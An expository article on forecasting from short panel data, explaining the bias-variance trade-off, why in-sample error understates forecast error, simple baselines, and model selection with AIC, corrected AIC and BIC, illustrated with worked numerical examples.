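# Forecasting from limited data: the bias-variance trade-off and how to test whether a model generalises

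## The task: forecasting from short records of several units

Forecasting means estimating a value that nobody has observed yet, such as a country's output next year or a firm's sales next month. Statisticians and economists usually do this with a rule whose details come from past data. Often there is little past data, perhaps one value a year over a decade for each of a dozen countries or regions. Economists use the term panel data for records of several units, such as countries, regions, firms or technologies, at several dates.

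Take an invented example, the yearly unemployment rate in 12 regions over 10 years, 120 observations in all. To have definite numbers, suppose that each rate is the sum of four parts:

- a common level of 8 percent;
- a fixed amount by which the region sits above or below that level, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 2 points across regions;
- a shock that moves all 12 regions together in a given year, with a standard deviation of 1 point;
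- a remainder peculiar to that region in that year, also with a standard deviation of 1 point.

Each year's shocks and remainders are independent of those in earlier years. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the last three parts have variances of 4, 1 and 1, which sum to 6. Real unemployment rates carry over more from one year to the next, which matters for the choice of baseline.

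### Models, parameters and fitting

A forecasting model is a function that takes the information available on the date of the forecast and returns a number for a later date. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, write it as g(X, θ), where X is everything known up to that date and θ is the model's parameters, the numbers estimated from the data. For example, "next year's rate equals *a* plus *b* times this year's rate" is a model with two parameters, *a* and *b*. Fitting it means searching for the values of *a* and *b* that bring its outputs closest to the recorded outcomes.

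One such rule for all 12 regions has two parameters. Separate rules for each region have 24 in total, and each pair is estimated from only one region's ten years of data. Pick and Timmermann (2024), in *Panel Data Forecasting*, warn that short histories give imprecise parameter estimates, which can lead to poor forecasts.

The horizon is the number of steps ahead that a forecast reaches, and it also reduces the data available for fitting. A rule that links one year's rate to the next needs pairs of consecutive years. Ten years contain only nine such pairs, so the 12 regions give 108 usable rows instead of 120. A rule that links a rate directly to the rate three years later has seven pairs per region, or 84 rows.

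### Squared error, noise and the two kinds of error

Fitting a model requires a measure of how close its forecasts are to the outcomes. The usual one is squared error, the average of the squared differences between them. One miss of two points counts as much as four misses of one point. The best forecast depends on the measure. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) explains that it is the mean of the possible outcomes under squared error and the median under absolute error (the size of the miss, without squaring).

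Scoring forecasts of the mean by absolute error can produce misleading rankings. Gneiting simulated a volatile asset price and compared a statistician, who knew the process behind the price and always forecast its mean, with a pessimist, who forecast 0.05 every day. The statistician had a much lower squared error (5.07 against 7.61), but the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97). This happened because absolute error favours forecasts of the median, which was less than half the mean.

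Squared error was the most common score in the 2008 academic journals that Gneiting surveyed. But in the three most recent of the four business surveys he collected, 44 to 52 percent of respondents used percentage errors and at most 10 percent used squared error. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, advised against mean squared error altogether. Squared error is a reasonable choice for the 12 unemployment rates, which share a scale. It would be a worse choice for the sales of 12 firms of very different sizes, because the largest firm would dominate the average.

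A model's in-sample error is its error on the data used to fit it. Its out-of-sample error is its error on cases not used in the fitting, which is what matters for forecasting. One of the simplest fitted models is each region's own ten-year average. In the invented data, its expected squared error is 1.8 on those ten years and 2.2 on year 11. The in-sample error is lower because the average was calculated from those ten values.

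The noise, which is the part of an outcome that no model using the given information could predict, lies between these two figures, at 2.0. Here it consists of next year's shared shock and next year's remainder, each with a variance of 1. The other 0.2 comes from estimating the region's level from only ten values, and with five years of records it would be 0.4. Pick and Timmermann derive the general form for a model fitted to one unit alone, which is the noise plus a term inversely proportional to the length of the history. What counts as noise depends on the information available. If half of next year's shock could be predicted from a survey of employers' hiring plans, that half would not be noise for anyone who had the survey.

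To test a model without waiting for year 11, forecasters hold back some of the observations they already have. The observations used for fitting are the training data, the ones held back are the test data, and the training share is the fraction of the available data used for training. Holding back the last two years of the example leaves 96 of 120 observations for training, a share of 80 percent. *On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data* (Cerqua, Letta and Pinto, 2024) uses the same share to illustrate the standard procedure. The share alone is a poor guide to how much data a model has to learn from, since 80 percent of a retailer's ten million receipts would be eight million observations.

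### Why 120 rows are not 120 independent pieces of evidence

*Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide to statistical practice, describes an ideal sample as one in which the observations are independent and each adds roughly the same amount of information. A table of regions by years departs from this ideal in two ways. Values within a region resemble each other, since a region with high unemployment in year 3 probably also has it in year 4. And a shock in one year hits all 12 regions, so the 12 values for that year record the same event.

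Medical statisticians have a formula for the first problem because they often study patients in groups, such as the patients of one clinic. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials under varying small sample structures* gives the formula in terms of the intra-cluster correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between groups. In the example this is 4 out of 6, or two thirds. The design effect, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance of an estimate, is 1 + (n − 1) × the correlation, with n observations per group. With ten years per region, it is 1 + 9 × 2/3 = 7. So for estimating the average rate across regions of this kind, the 120 rows give about as much information as 17 independent ones.

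If the ten values in each region were identical, the effective sample size would fall to 12, the number of regions. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the same limit for patients within a practice. The reduction is this large only when values within a group are strongly correlated. At a correlation of 0.01 and ten observations per group, the design effect is 1.09.

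Because of the shared shocks, each value has one sixth of its variance in common with the value for each of the 11 other regions in the same year. This adds 11 × 1/6 to the design effect, raising it to 8.8, so the table holds about as much information as 14 independent observations.

That count applies to the overall average and differs for other quantities. The level of region 7 has ten separate readings, one for each year, and the other 110 rows help only indirectly in estimating it. The national interest rate is the same in every region in a given year, so the data contain only ten values for estimating its effect, each repeated 12 times. Adding more regions would add rows but no new interest rates.

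### Three forecasting questions

Armstrong held that forecasting methods should ideally be evaluated in the situations where people will use them. The 12-by-10 table could be used in at least three such situations, some much harder than others.

Predicting a known region in a new year is forecasting in the everyday sense, and Cerqua and colleagues give early-warning systems as a typical use. The forecaster has the region's history but does not know next year's shock. In the invented data, forecasting with the region's own average gives an expected squared error of 2.2.

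*A new region in known years.* Suppose a statistical office measures unemployment in 12 regions and wants to estimate it in a thirteenth, where it has no unemployment records but knows other facts, such as the mix of industries. Cerqua and colleagues compare this task to filling in missing data. The office can learn each year's shock from the other regions, but it doesn't know the new region's own level. If it had no other facts and used the average of the 12 regions in the same year, its expected squared error would be 5.4.

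For a new region in a new year, the records contain no data on either the region's level or the year's shock, and the average of all past values has an expected squared error of 6.4. Pick and Timmermann discuss the closely related "cold-start" problem and give the number of users of a new app as one example.

A good result on one of these questions is therefore weak evidence about the others, and each question needs its own way of holding back data. Cerqua and colleagues mention a test that keeps both new units and new periods out of the training data, but they caution that it may be too restrictive for some research goals. Someone who only needs to forecast next year's rate in the same 12 regions doesn't need a model that also works in a thirteenth.

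### The baselines

A squared error of 2.2 means little without a baseline to compare it with. A baseline is a forecast that takes little or no fitting, and panel data have three obvious ones. The no-change forecast repeats the region's last value. The region's own average is the mean of its ten years. The average of all regions is the mean of all 120 values, so it is the same forecast for every region.

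*Low-hanging fruit*, a textbook chapter on simple forecasts, explains that the historical mean is the best forecast for values that scatter randomly around a fixed level, and that no change is the best forecast for a random walk, a series in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step. The average of all regions is a good forecast when the regions hardly differ, or when their histories are too short to show how they differ.

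The invented data have fixed levels. To see how much this matters, change the rules so that the regions start from equally scattered levels and each rate then takes an independent random step every year, with a standard deviation of 1 point and no other noise. The expected squared errors for year 11 in a known region are:

| Baseline | What it assumes | Fixed levels | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
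| No change | The latest value contains all that matters | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Region's own average | The region has a stable level of its own | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| Average of all regions | The regions are much alike | 5.8 | 13.2 |

The first two trade places. With fixed levels, no change takes last year's shock for a lasting one. With random walks, the region's average gives as much weight to year 1 as to year 10, although year 1 has long ceased to matter. Ten values are often too few to tell which world a region lives in, so it is prudent to compute all the baselines that the question allows. (For a new region, only the average of all regions is available.)

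A model looks better when it is compared with a weak baseline. In the fixed-level data, a perfect model using only past rates would have an error of 2.0, equal to the noise. The same forecasts would be 9 percent better than the region's own average and 65 percent better than the average of all regions. To guard against this, the forecasting software that Gogas (2026) describes in *4Cast Lab* compares every model with either no change or the historical mean, whichever is stronger on the training data.

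Even these simple forecasts are hard to beat. *Low-hanging fruit* cites a study by Morlidge in which half of the forecasts made across several businesses were no better than a no-change forecast. Hewamalage and colleagues note that nothing can truly beat a no-change forecast for a random walk, so any model that appears to do so has been lucky. When Gogas simulated random walks and reported whichever of ten models did best on the test data, 32 percent of the simulated data sets showed a false success.

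*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) compared complex models with a very simple benchmark on data from a survey that follows the same people over time. For the median outcome, the complex models improved very little on the benchmark. They improved on it a lot for some outcomes, but for one of these, a model with two predictors nearly matched the best complex model. A large gain over a very simple benchmark can therefore also mean that a slightly less simple model would have predicted about as well.

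A forecaster first has to understand where the error above the noise comes from. It comes from bias, which is roughly a method's systematic error, and variance, which is roughly its sensitivity to the particular training data. The forecaster can then choose between simpler and more complex models and decide how much data to train on. The next steps are to decide whether the regions should share a model, design the test, and judge its result.

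## Why a model that fits better can forecast worse

In the invented unemployment data, forecasting year 11 with a region's own average gave an expected squared error of 2.2, compared with 5.8 for the average of all regions. Noise accounts for 2.0 of each figure, and the rest can be split algebraically into bias and variance.

### Splitting the expected error

Let *y* be the outcome for one case, such as region 7 in year 11. The best possible forecast, *f*, is the mean of all the outcomes that could follow from the information available. A method produces its forecast, *g*, from the training data. If the ten years happened again many times, with every region at the same level but with new shocks and remainders, the same method would produce a slightly different *g* each time. The average of these forecasts is *m*.

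*The bias bias* (Brighton and Gigerenzer, 2015) defines bias and variance through a thought experiment in which a forecaster fits one model to every possible sample of a given size. Bias is the gap between the true function *f* and *m*, the average of the fitted models. Variance is the average squared distance of the fitted models *g* from *m*.

The miss of a single forecast is

*y* − *g* = (*y* − *f*) + (*f* − *m*) + (*m* − *g*)

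This holds for any numbers, because *f* and *m* cancel. Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each bracket plus twice the product of each pair of brackets. The next step is to average everything over the repeat samples and over the possible outcomes of the new case. The products all average to zero:

- (*y* − *f*) × (*f* − *m*): The gap between *f* and *m* is the same number in every repeat, and *y* − *f* averages to zero because *f* is the mean of *y*.
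- (*f* − *m*) × (*m* − *g*): The gap between *f* and *m* is again a constant, and *m* − *g* averages to zero because *m* is the mean of *g*.
- (*y* − *f*) × (*m* − *g*): Both brackets vary, and each averages to zero. If the noise in the new case is independent of the training data, the average of the product equals the product of the averages, which is zero.

Only the squares remain:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

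Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, derives the same result, also assuming that the outcomes are independent of the forecasts. None of the three parts can be negative, so no method can have an expected error below the noise.

For a known region in year 11, averaged over the 12 regions, the baselines split as follows:

| Baseline | Noise | Squared bias | Variance | Expected squared error |
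|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Region's own average | 2.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Average of all regions | 2.0 | 3.7 | 0.1 | 5.8 |

The no-change forecast is right on average, but it carries forward the shock and remainder from year 10. The average of all regions hardly varies from one repeat to the next, but it misses a typical region's level by almost two points. Longer records would reduce only the variance. With 20 years of data, the variance of the region's own average would fall to 0.1, while the squared bias of the average of all regions would stay at 3.7.

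### Why in-sample error is too low

The product of the noise and the forecast's own variation averages to zero when the two are independent, but in the training data they aren't. Year 3's rate is one of the ten values in the region's average, so an unusually high shock in year 3 also raises that year's forecast a little. The forecast partly follows the noise, which makes the in-sample error smaller.

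The size of the effect depends on the covariance between outcome and forecast, which measures how much they move together. Each year's rate has a weight of one tenth in the average, so the covariance is one tenth of the noise, or 0.2. This lowers the in-sample error by twice that amount, to 2.0 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 1.8, the figure in the previous section.

According to *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (Rosset and Tibshirani, 2017), the gap between a model's in-sample error and its error on new outcomes is, in general, twice the average covariance between the outcomes and the fitted values. Least squares, the usual method, chooses the coefficients that minimise the in-sample squared error. Its gap is 2 × noise × *k*/*n*, where *k* is the number of coefficients and *n* is the number of training cases. A model with more coefficients can follow the noise more closely, so its in-sample error is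 further below its error on new outcomes.

This formula assumes that the new cases have the same predictor values as the training cases. Usually their values differ, and Rosset and Tibshirani prove that the expected error of least squares is then at least as large, and usually larger. They also show that this can fail to hold for ridge regression, which pulls coefficients towards zero, when the pull is strong.

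Researchers still often judge models by fit alone. *To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) reports a search of 1,072 papers published in two leading information systems journals between 1990 and 2006. Only 52 made predictive claims, and only seven of those did proper predictive modelling or testing.

### An example with ten predictors

Suppose an outcome is the sum of noise with a variance of 1 and the effects of ten independent predictors, each following a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero. Two predictors are fairly strong and add 0.2 each to the outcome's variance. The other eight are weak and add 0.0125 each. The outcome's total variance is 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.5.

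One forecaster fits the true model with all ten predictors by least squares. Another uses only the two strong ones. Someone who uses no predictors at all would always forecast zero, the outcome's mean, with an expected squared error of 1.5. For a model with *k* predictors and *n* training cases, the expected errors are:

- out-of-sample error = (1 + omitted variance) × (1 + *k*/(*n* − *k* − 1))
- in-sample error = (1 + omitted variance) × (1 − *k*/*n*)

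The omitted variance is the part of the outcome's variance that comes from predictors outside the model. Because the predictors are independent, the omitted ones act as extra noise, so the two-predictor model has a noise variance of 1.1. The average squared error in each fitted coefficient is this variance divided by *n* − *k* − 1, and the *k* coefficients together add *k* times that amount to the forecast error. In the training data, fitting them instead lowers the error by a share *k*/*n* of the noise variance. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, prove a general version of the out-of-sample formula and credit the case with fewer predictors than observations to Breiman and Freedman (1983).

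| Training cases | Two predictors, in-sample | Two predictors, out-of-sample | Ten predictors, in-sample | Ten predictors, out-of-sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.99 | 1.23 | 0.50 | 2.11 |
| 50 | 1.06 | 1.15 | 0.80 | 1.26 |
| 91 | 1.08 | 1.13 | 0.89 | 1.13 |
| 200 | 1.09 | 1.11 | 0.95 | 1.05 |

With 20 cases, the true model fits about twice as well as the two-predictor model but forecasts much worse. Its forecast error is higher than the 1.50 from using no predictors, and it needs more than 31 cases to beat that. The true model has no bias, but its variance is 1.11. The two-predictor model has a squared bias of 0.10 and a variance of 0.13.

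With 20 cases, the true model's error rises from 0.50 on the data used to fit it to 2.11 on new cases. New outcomes at the same predictor values would raise it to 1.50, an increase equal to Rosset and Tibshirani's 2 × *k*/*n*. New predictor values add the remaining 0.61.

This is overfitting, in which a model fits noise in the training data, which raises its out-of-sample error. In-sample error doesn't reveal the problem, because adding predictors to a least-squares model never increases that error. The larger model can always match the smaller one by setting the extra coefficients to zero. In the table, the ten-predictor model has the lower in-sample error at every sample size, but it forecasts better only above 91 cases.

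The example also favours the small model by assuming that someone knows which two predictors are strong, which a real forecaster may not. With 20 cases, a forecaster who picked one of the ten predictors at random would have an expected error of 1.53, slightly worse than using none.

### When a weak predictor is worth including

The out-of-sample formula also shows when a real but weak predictor is worth including. Suppose that a model already has *k* predictors. Let *S* be the variance that it would leave unexplained even with perfectly estimated coefficients, which is the noise plus the omitted variance. One of the omitted predictors contributes *d* to that variance. Since 1 + *k*/(*n* − *k* − 1) equals (*n* − 1)/(*n* − *k* − 1), the expected errors are:

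- without the predictor: *S* × (*n* − 1)/(*n* − *k* − 1)
- with the predictor: (*S* − *d*) × (*n* − 1)/(*n* − *k* − 2)

Multiplying out, the model with the predictor has the lower error when

*d*/*S* > 1/(*n* − *k* − 1)

So the predictor has to account for more than 1/(*n* − *k* − 1) of the unexplained variance. For a weak predictor in the example, *d* is 0.0125 and *S* is 1.1, so *n* − 3 must be greater than 88, which means *n* must be greater than 91. Adding the predictor lowers *S* by 0.0125 and raises *k* by one, so the threshold for the next weak predictor is also 91. It is therefore best to include all eight weak predictors when there are more than 91 cases and none of them when there are fewer.

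Leaving a predictor out sets its coefficient to zero, which is wrong by the whole coefficient, while including it means using an estimate, which is wrong by the estimation error. The rule therefore says that a predictor is worth including when its true coefficient is larger than the standard error of its estimate (the typical size of the estimation error). A forecaster can be certain that an effect exists and still forecast better by ignoring it, because the size of the effect has to be estimated.

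When the record is short, a new predictor has to explain more of the variance to improve forecasts. In the unemployment example, a model for one region has nine pairs of consecutive years. If it already estimates an intercept and a coefficient for last year's rate, another predictor would have to explain roughly a sixth of the remaining variance. Few economic indicators are likely to explain that much for a single region.

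Shmueli concludes more generally that scientists who want to explain a phenomenon try to minimise bias, so that their model represents the underlying theory as accurately as possible. To predict the phenomenon, they should minimise bias and variance together, and may do better with a model that is wrong in theory.

### Demonstrations

Brighton and Gigerenzer demonstrate overfitting with London's mean daily temperatures in 2000. They drew 50 days at random and fitted polynomials, curves that become more flexible as their degree increases, from degree 1 (a straight line) to degree 12. They measured each curve's error on those 50 days and its error in predicting the other days of the year, and averaged the results over 5,000 random samples. The error on the 50 days fell with each added degree, but the error on the other days fell and then rose, and was lowest for curves of low to intermediate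 degree. A degree-3 curve follows the rise to summer and the fall afterwards, while a degree-12 curve also follows monthly fluctuations.

The test days in this demonstration fell between the training days, in the same year. Warm and cold spells last several days, so a flexible curve that followed a warm spell in the training data would also have been roughly right on nearby test days. The flexible curves would probably have done worse at forecasting the temperatures of 2001, because the fluctuations of 2000 would not have recurred on the same dates.

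In *Simplicity in forecasting*, a talk for forecasting practitioners, Kolassa (2016) simulated 10,000 monthly series, so the correct model was known. Kolassa used 12 months of each series for fitting and the next 12 for testing. Every value was the sum of a base of 140, a seasonal effect and noise with a standard deviation of 30. The seasonal effect rose from 0 in January to 16 in June and July, and was back at 0 in December. The simple model forecast a constant level. The correct model also estimated the strength of the seasonal pattern, whose shape Kolassa supplied.

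The correct model fitted better than the simple model but forecast worse. Its error was not lower in any calendar month, and it was higher in January, June, July and December, when the seasonal effect is furthest from its average.

With Kolassa's settings, the expected in-sample error works out to 750 for the correct model and 855 for the simple one. Out-of-sample, the errors are 1,050 and 1,005. The simple model has a squared bias of about 30 because it ignores the seasons. Estimating the seasonal strength removes that bias but adds a variance of 75. The true coefficient is 1, and with 12 months of data the standard error of its estimate is about 1.6. Three years of data would cut the standard error to about 0.9, and the correct model would then forecast slightly better than the simple one.

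A forecaster who didn't know the shape of the seasonal pattern would have to estimate 12 monthly levels from 12 values. The forecast for each month would then be last year's value for that month, with an expected error of 1,800.

Brighton and Gigerenzer also cite a comparison on real data by Wübben and Wangenheim (2008), who predicted which customers of three businesses would remain active. The complex model was a probability model of purchases and departures, with parameters estimated from 40 weeks of transactions. The simple rule classed customers as inactive if they had bought nothing for a set period, such as nine months. Over the next 40 weeks, the simple rule was right for 83 percent of clothing customers and the complex model for 75 percent. For airline customers, the rule was right for 77 percent and the model for 74 percent. Both were right for 77 percent of music customers.

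Brighton and Gigerenzer attribute such results to the low variance of a rule with only one parameter. This is an interpretation, because the percentages do not measure bias and variance separately. Experienced managers had recommended the cutoff periods, so the rule also drew on knowledge from outside the 40 weeks.

### Recent measurements

In *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025) varied the complexity of models that forecast the monthly change in the US unemployment rate one month ahead from 130 economic and financial series. The models ranged from linear ones to small neural networks (models that pass the inputs through layers of adjustable weights), with a penalty on large weights. The first forecast, in January 1980, used only about 240 months of data.

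They measured complexity by how much a model's fitted forecasts moved during the training period. The index is 0 if the forecast is the same every month and 1 if it moves as much as that of a model with no penalty. They chose their settings on forecasts for 1980 to 1999 and tested the models on the months from 2000 on. They scored the forecasts by quantile loss, which is proportional to absolute error at the median. The table gives the test loss relative to that of the constant forecast, for the median and for the 95th percentile, which the change in unemployment should exceed only 5 percent of the time.

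| Complexity index | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0% | −6% | 0% | +6% | +18% | +50% |
| 95th percentile | 0% | −29% | −25% | −18% | +16% | +30% |

For the median, the evidence that overfitting harms forecasts is much stronger than the evidence that a little complexity helps. The 6 percent gain is about 1.2 times its standard error, while the 50 percent loss is more than five times its standard error. The predictors contained more information about large rises in unemployment, so a wider range of models beat the constant forecast for those rises.

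How much high complexity worsened the forecasts also depended on the kind of model. At an index of 1, a purely linear model was only 13 percent worse than the constant forecast for the median. The index is therefore a rough guide. It measures how much the forecasts vary from month to month in one sample, whereas the variance term in the bias-variance split measures how much they change from one training sample to another.

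Measuring variance takes many training samples. In *Continuous Horizon Forecasting*, Wolff, Zackrone and colleagues (2026) simulated 80 independent training samples, each with eight short series, from three known processes. They fitted neural networks to every sample and split the error at each horizon, up to 20 steps, into noise, squared bias and variance. Because they knew the processes, they could calculate the best possible forecast and therefore the bias.

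The paper mainly compared three ways of forecasting several steps ahead. The direct method fits separate parameters for each horizon, while the multi-step method shares parameters across horizons. The proposed method also shares parameters, and treats the horizon as a continuous quantity. On a linear process, all three had almost no bias, but the direct method had a high variance because it had to estimate more parameters from the same data. At the highest noise level, the proposed method's variance was roughly 40 to 55 percent lower than the direct method's on all three processes.

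On the linear process with the most noise, their own method had a higher total error than a recursive method, which forecasts one step and feeds the result back in to forecast the next. On a process with almost no noise, the recursive method did visibly worse because of its bias, while the other methods all came close to the best possible forecast because variance hardly mattered with so little noise to fit.

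Wolff and colleagues also varied the length of the series. On a nonlinear process, their method did as well as the multi-step one on short series and better on longer ones. In their approximate theory, variance is inversely proportional to series length, as it is for a region's own average in the unemployment example. Under further assumptions, variance is also proportional to the number of shared parameters.

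Bias can be split into two parts. The first is the error a model would have even with its best possible parameters, and more data of the same kind cannot remove it. The second is the gap between the forecast with those parameters and the model's average forecast after training on limited data.

### Limits of the split

The exact split depends on squared error. Heskes considers measures that are continuous, never negative, and zero only when forecast and outcome agree. Heskes calls a split clean if the parts add up to the expected error, the bias depends only on a central outcome and a central forecast, and the variance does not depend on the outcomes. Up to a change of variables, squared error is the only symmetric measure with a clean split. Absolute error has none. The same goes for zero-one error, which counts each wrong classification as one. (Some asymmetric measures for probability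 forecasts do have one.)

With zero-one error, variance can reduce the error rate, which can never happen with squared error. Suppose that it is certain to rain. A method that forecasts dry weather whatever its training sample has an error rate of 100 percent. Another method forecasts dry weather in 60 percent of samples and rain in the rest. Its most common forecast is just as wrong, and its forecasts vary more, but its error rate is only 60 percent.

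The U-shaped curve is common but not guaranteed. In the ten-predictor example with 20 cases, adding predictors from strongest to weakest gives a U, with the expected error falling from 1.50 to 1.23 at two predictors and then climbing to 2.11 at ten. Adding the eight weak predictors first makes the error climb to 2.42 at eight predictors and then fall to 2.11 at ten. With 200 cases and the strongest predictors first, the error keeps falling through all ten predictors. Belkin and colleagues also find a striking difference between adding predictors in order of usefulness and adding them at random.

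The shape of the error curve also depends on how complexity is measured. Brighton and Gigerenzer point out that two models with the same number of parameters can differ in the patterns they can fit. *Regularization-wise double descent* (2022) varies the penalty in ridge regression instead of the number of predictors. The error curve is then a sum of several U-shaped curves, and if the predictors have different scales, the sum can have more than one dip. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) describes error that falls, rises and falls again as complexity grows, a pattern researchers have found in linear regression and neural networks. The second fall usually comes once a model has more parameters than training cases, which a later section covers.

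With a single real dataset, neither bias nor variance can be observed. Calculating bias requires the best possible forecast, which nobody has, and calculating variance requires other samples of the same history. Kolassa and Wolff and colleagues could separate them only because they had simulated their data. Chi and colleagues, working with one history of the US economy, could report only total losses. Refitting a model to reshuffled versions of the same data gives some idea of its variance, but every version of the unemployment table would contain the same ten yearly shocks.

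Held-back data give an estimate of a model's total error, but the right response depends on how much of that error is noise, squared bias or variance. A test error of 2.5 could be noise of 2.0 plus a squared bias of 0.5, in which case a more flexible model might help. It could also be noise of 2.0 plus a variance of 0.5, in which case a simpler model or more data would help. If nearly all the error is noise, only new information would help. In practice, forecasters compare the estimated total error of several models, using held-back data or criteria such as AIC, which add a penalty for each parameter to a measure of in-sample fit.

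## Choosing between simpler and more complex models

When the record is short, holding back data for testing makes the fitted model less accurate, and the test itself is very rough. Suppose the forecaster in the ten-predictor example has 20 cases and holds back five. Training on 15 cases instead of 20 raises the expected out-of-sample error of the two-predictor model from 1.23 to 1.28, and that of the ten-predictor model from 2.11 to 3.50. If the forecast errors follow a normal distribution, the average squared error over the five test cases has a standard error of about 63 percent of its expected value.

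One way to avoid this drawback would be to choose the simplest model on principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* lists several meanings of a "simpler" theory, such as fewer adjustable parameters, fewer extraneous assumptions or a more unified explanation. None of these obviously makes forecasts more accurate, but a 1973 result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike partly answers whether having fewer parameters does.

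### Akaike's criterion

The likelihood is the probability of the data under a model with particular parameter values. Maximum likelihood fitting chooses the values that make the training data most probable, so the likelihood of the training data makes the model look better than it is, just as in-sample error does. Akaike worked out how probable new data from the same process would be, on average, under the fitted model.

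In *Simplicity in Model Selection*, Norton (2012) explains the result with 100 coin tosses. One model fixes the chance of heads at one half and has no parameters to estimate. Another estimates the chance from the tosses. If 55 tosses come up heads, the log-likelihood is −69.31 for the fixed model and −68.81 for the estimated one. The estimated model always fits the tosses at least as well, even when the coin is fair.

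Norton then calculates how much of this advantage comes from overfitting. When there are many tosses, the log-likelihood under the estimated chance is on average ½ higher than under the true chance for the data used to make the estimate, and ½ lower for new data. The log-likelihood of the training data is therefore too high by an average of 1 as an estimate of the log-likelihood of new data, and every further parameter adds another 1.

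The correction subtracts 1 from the log-likelihood for each estimated parameter. With 55 heads, this lowers the estimated model's score to −69.81, below the fixed model's. The estimated model scores higher only with 42 heads or fewer, or 58 or more. A fair coin gives such a count in about 13 percent of runs, so the correction is right on average but sometimes favours the wrong model.

Akaike multiplied everything by −2, so that lower values are better. If the noise is normal and the forecaster estimates its variance, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) is, apart from a constant,

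AIC = *n* · ln(in-sample error) + 2*k*

*n* is the number of training cases, and *k* is the number of fitted coefficients plus one for the noise variance. This formula ranks models in the same order as in-sample error multiplied by e^(2*k*/*n*).

Norton emphasises that the derivation assumes a large sample and a model that can represent the true process. For small samples, statisticians add a correction of 2*k*(*k* + 1)/(*n* − *k* − 1), which brings the total penalty to 2*kn*/(*n* − *k* − 1). This is close to 2*k* in large samples but grows without limit as *k* approaches *n* − 1.

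With 20 cases, the expected in-sample errors in the ten-predictor example give these values:

| Model | *k* | In-sample error | AIC | Corrected AIC | Out-of-sample error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten predictors | 11 | 0.50 | 8.1 | 41.1 | 2.11 |
| Two predictors | 3 | 0.99 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 1.23 |
| No predictors | 1 | 1.50 | 10.1 | 10.3 | 1.50 |

AIC and corrected AIC are both lowest for the two-predictor model, which also forecasts best. But AIC ranks the ten-predictor model above the model with no predictors, even though it forecasts worse, while corrected AIC ranks all three in order of forecast accuracy. With 14 cases, AIC would be lowest for the ten-predictor model, whose expected out-of-sample error would then be 4.33. Corrected AIC would still be lowest for the two-predictor model.

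In practice, a forecaster has one sample, and the in-sample errors from that sample differ from the expected ones. AIC is lower for a model with ten predictors than for one with two in about 36 percent of random samples of 20 cases. For corrected AIC, this happens in fewer than one sample in 1,000.

The correction to AIC can also favour the simpler model too strongly. The ten-predictor model forecasts better above 91 cases, but when the criteria are calculated from expected in-sample errors, AIC starts to favour it at 77 cases and corrected AIC at 106. One reason is that the likelihood depends on a model's whole predicted distribution of outcomes. An overfitted model underestimates the noise, which lowers the likelihood of new data but does not affect the squared error of its forecasts.

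### Is simplicity itself a reason to expect accuracy?

Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions*, brought Akaike's result to philosophers of science. They argued that data can support a choice between forms of curve, because AIC estimates how accurately each form will predict. The traditional view was that data cannot determine the form, so prior probabilities, a preference for simplicity or a background theory has to settle it. Forster and Sober argued that simpler theories tend to predict better because they have fewer adjustable parameters to fit to noise. The same reasoning favours unified theories, which use one set of parameters for several phenomena, over ad hoc ones, which add a parameter for each observation that doesn't fit.

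#### The subfamily problem

Forster and Sober also found a problem with this account. Suppose a forecaster fits the ten-predictor model to 20 cases and presents the fitted equation, with its ten coefficients fixed, as a new model. Only the noise variance remains to be estimated, so *k* is 1 and AIC falls from 8.1 to −11.9. Corrected AIC is −11.6, so the correction does not help. The equation has not changed, and its expected out-of-sample error is still 2.11. Since this can be done with any model, following AIC blindly would mean always choosing the best fit.

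They answered that an estimate can be right on average and still be known to be wrong in a particular case. If you weigh something on a good kitchen scale, then toss a fair coin and add 10 kilograms for heads or subtract 10 for tails, the result is correct on average, but anyone who saw the coin knows whether it is too high or too low. Similarly, anyone who knows that the equation came from the best fit of a larger model knows that its AIC is too low.

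Fatollahi and Alishahi (2022), in *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection*, think this answer rules out too much. If a theory had specified those ten coefficients before anyone collected the data, the equation's AIC would be just as low, and by Forster and Sober's reasoning just as suspect. Yet the equation's match with the data would be strong evidence for the theory.

Fatollahi and Alishahi propose instead that forecasters include a model in the comparison only if they have a reason to consider it that doesn't come from the current data. This excludes equations copied from a fit and long lists of models that nobody had a reason to try. In a large sample, a useless predictor lowers AIC about 16 percent of the time. If a forecaster tries ten independent useless predictors one at a time, at least one lowers AIC in 82 percent of samples.

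In the table above, the two-predictor model has a *k* of 3 because the forecaster knew in advance which predictors were strong. Someone who picked the best-fitting of the 45 possible pairs would report the same *k* after much more overfitting. It is therefore sensible to write down a short list of candidate models before looking at the data.

#### Bayesian alternatives

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces the penalty of 2 per parameter with ln(*n*), which is 3.0 for 20 cases. In the example, BIC is 8.8 for two predictors, 11.1 for none and 19.1 for ten, which ranks the models correctly, since lower is better. But BIC is designed to find the most probable model, which may not forecast best. When calculated from expected in-sample errors, BIC is lower for two predictors than for ten until there are 423 cases, although the ten-predictor model forecasts better above 91 cases.

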